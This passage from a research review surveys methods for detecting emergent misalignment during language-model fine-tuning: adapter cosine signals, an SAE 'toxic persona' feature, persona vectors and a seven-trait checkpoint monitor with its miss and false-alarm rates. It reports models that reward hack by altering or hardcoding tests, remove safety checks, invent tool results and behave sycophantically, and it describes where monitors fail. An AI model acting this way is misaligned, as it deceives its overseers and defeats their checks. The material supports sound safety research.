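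In adapters of higher rank, the matrices B and A can turn without changing the model. Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A, where R is any invertible matrix, leaves the product BA the same.

A turn also doesn't identify which behaviour is changing. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during this kind of fine-tuning, and that alignment declined after changes in style and persona had peaked. If that is typical, a signal that responds to any change in direction would mostly detect changes other than misalignment.

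### A spike that did not match the misbehaviour

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial advice questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In their main experiment, they trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, for about 700 steps each. One version used a single rank-1 adapter, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At intervals during training, they asked the model each of the usual eight questions 50 times.

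The cosine spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but Rao and colleagues found no corresponding change in the rate of misaligned answers. The spike did not recur in the later phases. Instead, the cosine oscillated, and its peaks and troughs grew larger from one phase to the next, whether training was making the model better or worse. An alarm based on these peaks would have gone off repeatedly during the safe phase. The size of the gradient, which the earlier team had also used, gave no consistent signal of misalignment either.

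This counts against the signal, but less than it first seems to. Rao and colleagues compare the spike from the single-adapter run with misalignment rates from the run with adapters throughout the model. The two runs differ in rank, learning rate and number of trained parameters, so there is no reason to expect their transitions to occur at the same step. In the single-adapter run, misalignment rose soon after the risky training began, but the paper does not compare that rise with the spike in detail.

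The behavioural tests were also much further apart than the cosine measurements. Rao and colleagues saved the adapter every five steps but tested every 25th checkpoint, which would mean one test every 125 steps. They also report a result after five steps of safe training, so some tests must have been closer together. With tests only at steps 125 and 250, nobody could tell whether behaviour changed just before or just after the spike at step 200.

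The absence of a spike in the third phase is also hard to interpret. In the first version of the experiment, the model stayed aligned when training returned to the risky answers. The paper doesn't specify whether the cosine curves come from that version. If they do, a good signal should not have spiked in the third phase, though the many peaks would still be false alarms.

### Answer length and the limits of the replication

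In that first version, training on only 40 safe examples almost removed the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. One might conclude that emergent misalignment is shallow, or that a realigned model becomes immune to it.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again in the third phase. They don't establish why length matters, but longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so each safe example may have had a larger effect.

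Answer length could mislead an internal monitor in the same way. If the good examples in a comparison run are longer than the bad ones, the monitor might separate the two runs by length alone, and a researcher could mistake that difference for a signal of misalignment. The examples in the two runs therefore need to match in length and style as well as topic.

The replication covers one model with 14 billion parameters and mainly one dataset, although Rao and colleagues report similar behaviour with bad medical advice. They found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, so their misalignment rates come from only the eight original questions. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the rate on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the overall amount of misbehaviour, which makes them a reasonable test for a broad change but a poor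 one for a narrower change. The spike might have matched a change in deception that nobody measured.

The study shows that a turn in the adapter vectors is not a dependable sign that misalignment is beginning, since the cosine also varied widely while the model was learning safe answers. It doesn't rule out that the vectors sometimes turn when misalignment begins.

Labelled signals might detect misalignment better than unlabelled ones. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method by Fierro and Roger (2025) that compares the change in a model's weights with a direction known to produce misalignment. The method can detect misalignment during training without any generated answers, but the evidence so far comes from models with 7 billion parameters. Other researchers look for labelled directions in the activations, including OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature and the traits in *Trait-space Monitoring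 for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026).

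## OpenAI's persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a labelled direction in GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. They trained separate copies of the model on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They then searched the copies' activations for changes and tested which ones affected behaviour.

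### Splitting activations into features

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the whole activation as a sum of a few directions:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, and each d is the fixed direction of one feature. The number z in front of each d is how active that feature is. For a token in a French recipe, the sum might be 3 times a "cooking" direction plus 2 times a "French" direction.

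The SAE's encoder computes the z values from h and sets all but the largest few to zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions, and training adjusts both parts to make the sum as close to h as possible. With so few features active at once, many come to match something a person can recognise, although training doesn't guarantee this.

Wang and colleagues' SAE has 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 are active on any token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training, using 136 billion tokens. They chose the base model because they expected the features behind broad changes in behaviour to form during pretraining. They then applied the SAE unchanged to the chat model and its fine-tuned copies.

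### From 2.1 million features to ten

The comparison narrows the features down in five steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, subtract its average activation in the original from its average in the fine-tuned model.
2. Average these increases over nine fine-tuned models, and keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
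3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations at every token, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. Keep the 40 features that cause the most misaligned answers.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest one that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
5. Read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly, and describe what they have in common.

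Adding a direction in this way is called steering. It replaces h with h + αd, where α is the strength, and tests whether a feature can cause the behaviour, which the ranking alone cannot show. None of the nine features that increased most made the final ten. The feature with the strongest effect under steering ranked 10th, and another of the ten ranked 573rd.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues call feature 10 the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. One example in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is a transcript of a German wartime pilot laughing about firing on a crowded market square.

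In chats, the feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the model to play a character without rules. If we pick one of these character jailbreaks and one ordinary request at random, the feature's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. If we replace the ordinary request with a jailbreak that doesn't rely on a character, the peak is higher on the character jailbreak 93% of the time. The feature therefore seems to represent a kind of speaker more than harmful requests in general.

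Steering provides the causal evidence. When Wang and colleagues added the direction to the original GPT-4o, it gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. It almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

These tests show that the feature can produce and reduce misalignment, but it probably does not account for all of the misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. OpenAI also describes steering as something of a "blunt instrument" because steered answers are sometimes incoherent or break off.

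Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the feature, without any further training, and measured the model's loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice dataset. Gradient descent can therefore fit bad car advice better just by making this feature more active, which also strengthens the villain character's other traits.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a geometric explanation by Minegishi and colleagues, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, moving 1 unit along the first also moves 0.3 units along the second. In a small Gemma model, removing the half of a mixed training set that was closest to toxic features reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57. A filter based on a language model's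 judgements had a comparable effect, so the geometry helps explain the misalignment but doesn't clearly provide a better way to reduce it.

Other features become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature whose activation fell most is strongest when the assistant's turn begins. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing such features in the original model often caused little misalignment, so they seem to act more as protection against it. A monitor that tracked only increases in feature activation would miss these decreases.

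### A rise at 5% bad data

Among the models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the models' answers also separated them perfectly. It is more useful to test whether the feature changes in models that pass the behavioural test.

To find out, Wang and colleagues kept the size of the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad.

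| Bad examples | Share at which the feature had clearly risen | Share at which misalignment was measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

With 300 bad examples among 6,000, the feature rose substantially while the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was much more sensitive than the score at this share of bad data. However, the series compares separate models trained on different shares of bad data, each measured at the end of its training run, so it does not show whether the feature would rise before the behaviour within one run.

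The models trained on 5% bad data also finished with a score of 0%. A developer who stopped such a run because the feature rose might have prevented a hidden tendency or reacted to a false alarm. We can't tell which from this experiment, but a rise at 5% could still be a useful sign that the training data need checking.

Part of the gap may come from the behavioural test. The grader rates each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned, so answers could move from 1 to 3 without changing the score. Similarly, a model can get more tokens right without improving its exact-match score. The average rating would be a fairer comparison.

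Testing for vulnerable code was also more sensitive than testing for broader misbehaviour. As the share of insecure code increased, the model's tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its baseline first.

The feature gave another early indication in a model trained to reward hack. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests by changing them, skipping them or hardcoding their results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Its toxic persona feature was still more active than in a comparison model trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

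In other behavioural tests, the reward-hacking model more often claimed to have results from tools it couldn't use, removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, and answered questions about events it couldn't know about. So the feature did indicate a real problem that the main test had missed, even though the researchers had selected it for a different kind of misbehaviour. But a developer who ran these other tests would have found the problem without the feature.

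The label "toxic persona" doesn't fit all of this misbehaviour either. Steering with the feature made the model remove safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase its false claims about tools. Steering with a separate feature, which is most active on conversations where one character deceives another, did increase those claims.

The toxic persona feature can also stay low when the misalignment score rises. After only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at moderate to high rates, along with many incoherent ones, but the feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, in which garbled answers sometimes happen to be offensive. If so, the feature's low activation was accurate, but a developer would need another signal to notice the damage.

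### How the feature moves during realignment

Wang and colleagues did follow the feature over training steps as a misaligned model became aligned again. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on good examples, four per step. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned if the examples were secure code, and 0.5% if they were correct health advice.

The toxic persona feature's activation fell along with the misalignment score in both runs. In the model realigned with health advice, it did not return to its original level, although the main test showed almost no remaining misalignment. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different field mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while training in the same field reverses more of the original change.

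The raised feature may therefore reflect a tendency that the main test no longer detects. Similarly, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments passed the ordinary test but misbehaved under hostile prompts. Nobody tested whether the GPT-4o model would do the same. The realignment curves also don't show that the feature falls before the behaviour does, and even if it fell first, it might not rise first when misalignment forms.

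The missing experiment would track both the feature and the average rating of the answers as a model becomes misaligned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does use a small SAE with 256 features at every checkpoint, as a baseline for its own method.

### Finding the feature without knowing the misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues already knew that their models were misaligned. They ranked the features using questions that bring out the misbehaviour, and judged the effects of steering using a grader that detects it. A developer looking for an unknown disposition would have neither the questions nor the grader.

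They tested whether the first step could work without this knowledge by ranking the features again, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions.

| Feature | Rank using misalignment questions | Rank using training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
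| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

The four features most relevant to misalignment stayed in the top 100, so someone who read the descriptions of those 100 would find all four. They would still have to recognise them as warning signs. A toxic persona would probably attract attention, but "sarcasm in fiction" sounds harmless. The ranking also came from models trained entirely on bad examples, and the features might be much harder to find when only 5% of the examples are bad.

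Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this answers only half of the objection. They don't know how to do the second step, testing which features cause misbehaviour, without a measure of the misbehaviour. They also call their case relatively straightforward, because the misalignment was easy to grade and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. In such a case, the misaligned features should be among the largest changes in the model, whereas ordinary post-training changes many things at once.

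Two members of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later pointed out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour, and that the comparison requires two closely related models. They expect the comparison to find even fewer causal features after broader fine-tuning.

Their alternative estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

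contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss on a misaligned answer by 0.5. Its contribution is 1, so returning it to its average would raise the loss by about 1.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared these contributions for 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. The 100 features with the largest differences included more that could change the behaviour when steered than the 100 features whose activation had increased most. The method needs only one model, but it also needs examples of the misbehaviour, so it is better for explaining a known disposition than for discovering an unknown one.

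The top feature in this analysis, labeled "provocative", was also the top feature for a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. A developer could not tell from a rise in that feature which of the two problems was forming.

### A replication in four open models

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues applied the comparison to models other than GPT-4o in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out.

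Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation again became more active, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering the largest Gemma model with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

But most of the 200 features with the largest increases in each comparison had no apparent connection to alignment. Vetter and colleagues read the descriptions and chose 126 candidates across the four models. Only 25 of these caused misalignment under steering, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict the strength of its effect. Features picked at random from the same lists almost never caused coherent misalignment. Human judgement about which descriptions looked suspicious was therefore essential, and an automatic alarm based on the largest increases would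 have lacked it.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of text that might have produced the features. They searched one million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. The features were most active on stories about villains, accounts of domination and mocking political commentary. For each of 23 features, they then fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 documents that most activated it, and the feature became more active in 21 cases.

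However, models with higher feature readings were not reliably misaligned. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues tested whether the human-written documents could make a model misaligned. Even after they turned the documents into questions and answers, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in the run that reached that rate were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0% in the same model, so the content mattered as well as the format. A monitor calibrated on synthetic data could therefore raise false alarms when a model trains on ordinary web text about villains.

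Both studies use an SAE that stays fixed during fine-tuning, so they can detect only changes in features that already exist. This works for a villainous character the model learned about in pretraining, but it might miss a disposition that required a new internal representation.

Crosscoders, one possible solution, learn a single set of features from both models' activations and can identify features that belong mainly to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents them as a way to look for "unknown unknowns", but only as a first step before other tests. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing versions are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a version designed to recover them.

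## A monitor that reads seven traits at each checkpoint

Wang and colleagues found OpenAI's persona feature among 2.1 million others by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. A developer looking for a particular trait can get a direction for it with much less work, by prompting the original model to show the trait and then its opposite. The developer can do this before fine-tuning starts, then measure the signal at every checkpoint.

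### Directions for named traits

In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions of this kind for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), who build on the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it as follows:

1. Write one system prompt that asks the model to show the trait and another that asks for the opposite.
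2. Let the model answer questions under both prompts, and have a second language model score each answer for the trait and for coherence.
3. Discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers in each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector v. Adding it to the model's activations makes the trait stronger. The dot product of v with the activations, called the projection, measures how far the activations lie in the direction of the trait.

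According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used them to identify fine-tuning data that would bring out a trait. For a training example, they compute the projection difference:

v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

Suppose the projection on a sycophancy vector is 5 for the training answer and 2 for the answer the model would have given. The difference is 3, so training on the example should make the model more sycophantic. If the model would already have given an equally sycophantic answer, the difference is 0 and training on the example should have little effect on its sycophancy.

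Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in *Concept Influence*, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each dataset, half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again, which substantially lowered the trait in the resulting model. Their own method, which also uses gradients, did best. The projection difference came close in many settings and took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for their method. A developer can calculate it before the first training step, so it gives earlier warning than any signal measured at checkpoints. But it is a forecast based on the data, so someone still has to check what the model learns.

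The existence of a persona vector is very weak evidence of a model's disposition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found that the vectors form within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, because the method doesn't work until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the humour vector was still barely effective at the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could steer the finished chat model.

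An alarm that went off when an evil direction appeared would therefore probably go off early in training for any model that learns from web text. A monitor has to measure the model's position along that direction and whether that position is changing.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides causal evidence that movement along such directions matters. Nadaf found a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the broad misalignment.

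### Directions in the weights

The labelled weight direction that Schreiber and Goldstein describe comes from Fierro and Roger's *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. One simple way to compare it with the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning is to take the cosine between the two. Rao and colleagues used the cosine to measure turns in the adapter's path. A higher cosine means that fine-tuning is moving the weights more directly towards misalignment. Two later studies give reasons to be cautious about weight readings in general.

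In one study, Nadaf measured how much more probability a model assigns to misaligned answers than to aligned ones, and calculated the direction in weight space that would raise this margin fastest. He then compared several weight changes with that direction.

| Change in the weights | Cosine |
|---|---|
| First training step on insecure code with the link between prompts and answers broken | 0.0316 |
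| First training step on harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| First training step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Whole fine-tuning run of three misaligned models | About 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Every real change is hundreds or thousands of times above the random level, so a comparison with random directions would make all of them look alarming. The misaligned models also have a lower reading than a model that has taken a single step on harmless chat. These results show why a weight monitor needs comparison runs on harmless data. They don't directly test Fierro and Roger's method, because Nadaf's direction is the local slope at the original weights, which may differ from a direction that produces misalignment over a whole run.

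Nadaf did find a difference when he held the content fixed. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The margin showed this expected order from the first step, but the models' behaviour never did. After 375 steps, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure-code runs, compared with 4.5–8.0% in the teaching-material runs.

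The second study, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), wrote a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model on other data. The original behaviour often returned to a substantial degree, even though fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning had changed the behaviour in another way, so a monitor that tracked only the edited direction would have shown almost no change.

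Nadaf also tested whether the geometry from singular learning theory distinguishes the persona directions from random ones. Along both, the loss rose with the square of the distance, as in the w² example, and not with a higher power, as in the w⁴ example. The persona directions had about seven times as much total curvature, but the local learning coefficient, in its exact definition, does not measure this.

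### From trait directions to an alarm

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built the most complete monitor of this kind in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They measure activations along seven trait directions and use the results to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

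For each trait, they write five system prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite, and combine each prompt with the same 30 questions. They record the activation at the last token of each input, just before the model starts its answer, which gives 150 activations per side without generating or filtering any text. The trait direction d is the difference between the two sides' average activations, scaled to length 1. They extract all seven directions from the original model and keep them fixed during fine-tuning.

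At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model. The prompts include technical, ethical, emotional and casual questions, and a few that pressure the model to agree, but none mentions the traits. If h₀ is the average activation before fine-tuning and hₖ is the average at checkpoint k, the drift for a trait is

(hₖ · d − h₀ · d) / |h₀|

Dividing by the length of h₀ makes the models comparable, since their activations differ in size by a factor of about 80. For example, suppose activations had only two entries, and the average moved from (3, 4), which has length 5, to (3, 3).

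| Trait | Direction | Projection before | Projection after | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.16 |
| Power-seeking | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.0 | 0.6 | +0.12 |

To turn the seven drift values into an alarm, Nghiem and colleagues needed training runs where they knew how the model behaved. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma). The calibration data were insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary maths problems. Each run used 1,000 examples and had 13 checkpoints, 10 steps apart. They repeated the runs with three random seeds.

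They had every checkpoint answer 72 open-ended questions once each and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. For each model, they then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate is above 6%, and the alarm goes off if its predicted rate is above 6%. They chose this threshold using only the calibration data.

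### Results on new datasets

The main test used three datasets held out from calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%). Nghiem and colleagues also fitted the same kinds of predictor to other signals.

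| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss, which developers already record, missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. The persona vector missed few but often raised false alarms. Seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, and random sets of seven missed 43.9%, so the number of directions doesn't explain the monitor's advantage.

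The false-alarm rate depends on the type of predictor. Gradient-boosted trees, fitted to the same seven numbers, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones. A linear model missed 16.6% and raised false alarms on 21.1%. The calibration data didn't clearly favour the random forest, which was slightly more accurate than the boosted trees but worse at ranking checkpoints by danger. A developer choosing in advance could reasonably have picked the boosted trees and had almost six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

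The held-out data also make the task easier than it sounds. All 24 runs that became dangerous used advice data, which resemble the medical advice used for calibration, while the 12 runs that stayed safe used number sequences. A monitor could do well on this test by recognising that a model had been training on advice.

Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran a matched comparison on extreme sports. They fine-tuned each model on stories that endorse reckless behaviour, and separately on safety-conscious stories that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompts. Depending on the model, 7.4–26.4% of the final answers were misaligned after training on the reckless stories, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the safe ones.

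Safe training also moved the activations a long way. In Llama, the drift was 72% as large as in the reckless runs, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints in this comparison, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, where the monitor missed half of the dangerous checkpoints.

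This is good evidence that the monitor responds to more than the subject of the training data or the amount of change. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the harmful content, because the two sets of stories come from different sources and may differ in style or length. Answer length made a large difference in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

The seven labels are much less informative than the overall alarm. In the calibration runs, 78.6% of the variance in drift lay along one line, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, harmless maths training and bad medical advice moved the model in nearly the same direction, though by different amounts. Three directions alone (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) reproduced the full monitor's results, and the most useful directions differed between models. Nghiem and colleagues say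 that the seven traits work as a joint coordinate system, not as separate tests. A fall along the honesty direction is therefore not evidence that the model has become dishonest in particular.

### The alarm usually comes with the behaviour

In the 24 runs that became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues compared the first alarm with the first checkpoint where more than 6% of answers were misaligned.

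| Timing of the first alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the behaviour crossed 6% | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After the behaviour crossed 6% | 4 |

The monitor's average lead was 0.4 steps and its median lead was 0. The longest lead was 20 steps, and the longest delay was 10. The lead averaged 10 steps for Llama on financial advice, but the monitor didn't give consistent warning across models and datasets. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a way to screen checkpoints with little compute, and don't claim that it gives reliable advance warning.

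The predictor was fitted to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect version would give the alarm exactly when the behaviour crossed the threshold, and an early alarm counts as an error. Fitting the predictor to the rate several checkpoints later could give advance warning, though the drift may not contain information about that later rate.

The timing is also less precise than it looks in the table. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so an alarm at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour could have come slightly before or after it. The behavioural test is noisy too. If all 72 answers can be scored, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6%, which counts as safe, and five give 6.9%, which counts as dangerous. A model that gives misaligned answers 4% of the time would have about a 16% chance of giving at least five, if the answers are independent. Some of the early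 and late alarms may therefore be due to chance in the behavioural test.

A more sensitive test would probably detect the change sooner. Nadaf's margin, for instance, uses the probabilities of fixed aligned and misaligned answers, so it can register a shift before the model writes any misaligned answer. It also requires no grader at each checkpoint. The trait monitor had almost no lead over a test with 72 answers, so it might well lag behind a measure like Nadaf's.

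### When dangerous checkpoints are rare

Nearly half of the held-out checkpoints were dangerous. In ordinary fine-tuning the share is presumably much smaller, and this changes what an alarm means even if the error rates stay the same. Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer monitors 100,000 of them:

- 100 checkpoints are dangerous, and the monitor catches about 98 of them.
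- 99,900 are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 2.0% of them, or 1,998.
- Of the 2,096 alarms, 98 are true, which is 4.7%.

The result depends strongly on the share of dangerous checkpoints.

| Dangerous checkpoints | True alarms per 100,000 checkpoints | False alarms per 100,000 checkpoints | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,820 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 982 | 1,980 | 33% |
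| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7% |

If 1 in 1,000 checkpoints is dangerous, an alarm is better used to trigger a behavioural test, as Nghiem and colleagues intend, than to stop the run. The developer would then test about 2% of the checkpoints and still catch 98% of the dangerous ones.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over all safe checkpoints. In the experiment, all five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early warnings scored as mistakes. None came from the 12 runs that stayed safe. If that pattern held generally, a developer whose runs were nearly all safe would see far fewer false alarms than the example predicts.

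Twelve runs are too few to rely on, though. If the true chance of a false alarm were 22% per run, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 12. All of these runs also used number sequences, which barely moved the activations, so they were an easy case.

Calibrating the monitor took 12 fine-tuning runs for each model, with 156 checkpoints in total, and testing each checkpoint with 72 questions requires about 11,200 graded answers. With the same number of answers, a developer could test the behaviour directly at every checkpoint of 12 new runs. The monitor therefore saves work only for someone who fine-tunes the same model many times. Some of the calibration runs must also deliberately make the model misaligned.

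### Where the calibration stops working

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor under several conditions that differed from those of its calibration. The results below are for the random forest.

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and training method | 1.8% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), no recalibration | 0% |
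| Qwen 2.5 14B, no recalibration | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, recalibrated | 16.4% |
| No advice data in calibration | 7.6% |
| No advice or extreme-sports data in calibration | 68.0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% |

Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, boosted trees did about as well as the random forest, missing 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. The drift went in nearly the same direction as with LoRA but reached its full size within 10 steps instead of about 60. The monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but its predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues found that threshold using the test results, which a developer wouldn't have.

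A forest fitted on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, which comes from a different family. It caught none of the 55 dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 2.5 14B, although one of the smaller models was also a Qwen 2.5. A linear predictor did better on Qwen 2.5 14B, missing 34.5% of them. A developer couldn't have known that the forest would work on one of the two larger models and fail on the other without running behavioural tests on them.

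A simpler explanation for the 68.0% result is that a random forest averages rates from its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate higher than any in that data. Without the advice and extreme-sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoint above 6%, so their alarms could never go off. Llama had only three such checkpoints, and its monitor also missed everything. Mistral had 65, mostly from insecure code and harmful requests, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. Calibration therefore needs enough dangerous examples, but they don't have to match the new data closely. There may be no such examples for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet produced in the model.

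The monitor fails on models that start out misaligned because its drift formula measures only change since the start of the run. It never raised an alarm in these runs, even when Nghiem and colleagues varied the threshold between 5% and 30%. The recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint at thresholds of 5% and 10%. At 22%, it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 10% of the safe ones. Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, so they would presumably need to measure drift from a checkpoint they had good reason to trust, rather than from the start of the latest stage.

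In longer training runs of 626 steps on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the models kept drifting while their behaviour stayed safe. An alarm based only on the distance along the main line of drift flagged about 69% of these harmless checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues then based the alarm on that distance, the training step, and the distance per step, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. This version caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms in three of the models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints in Gemma.

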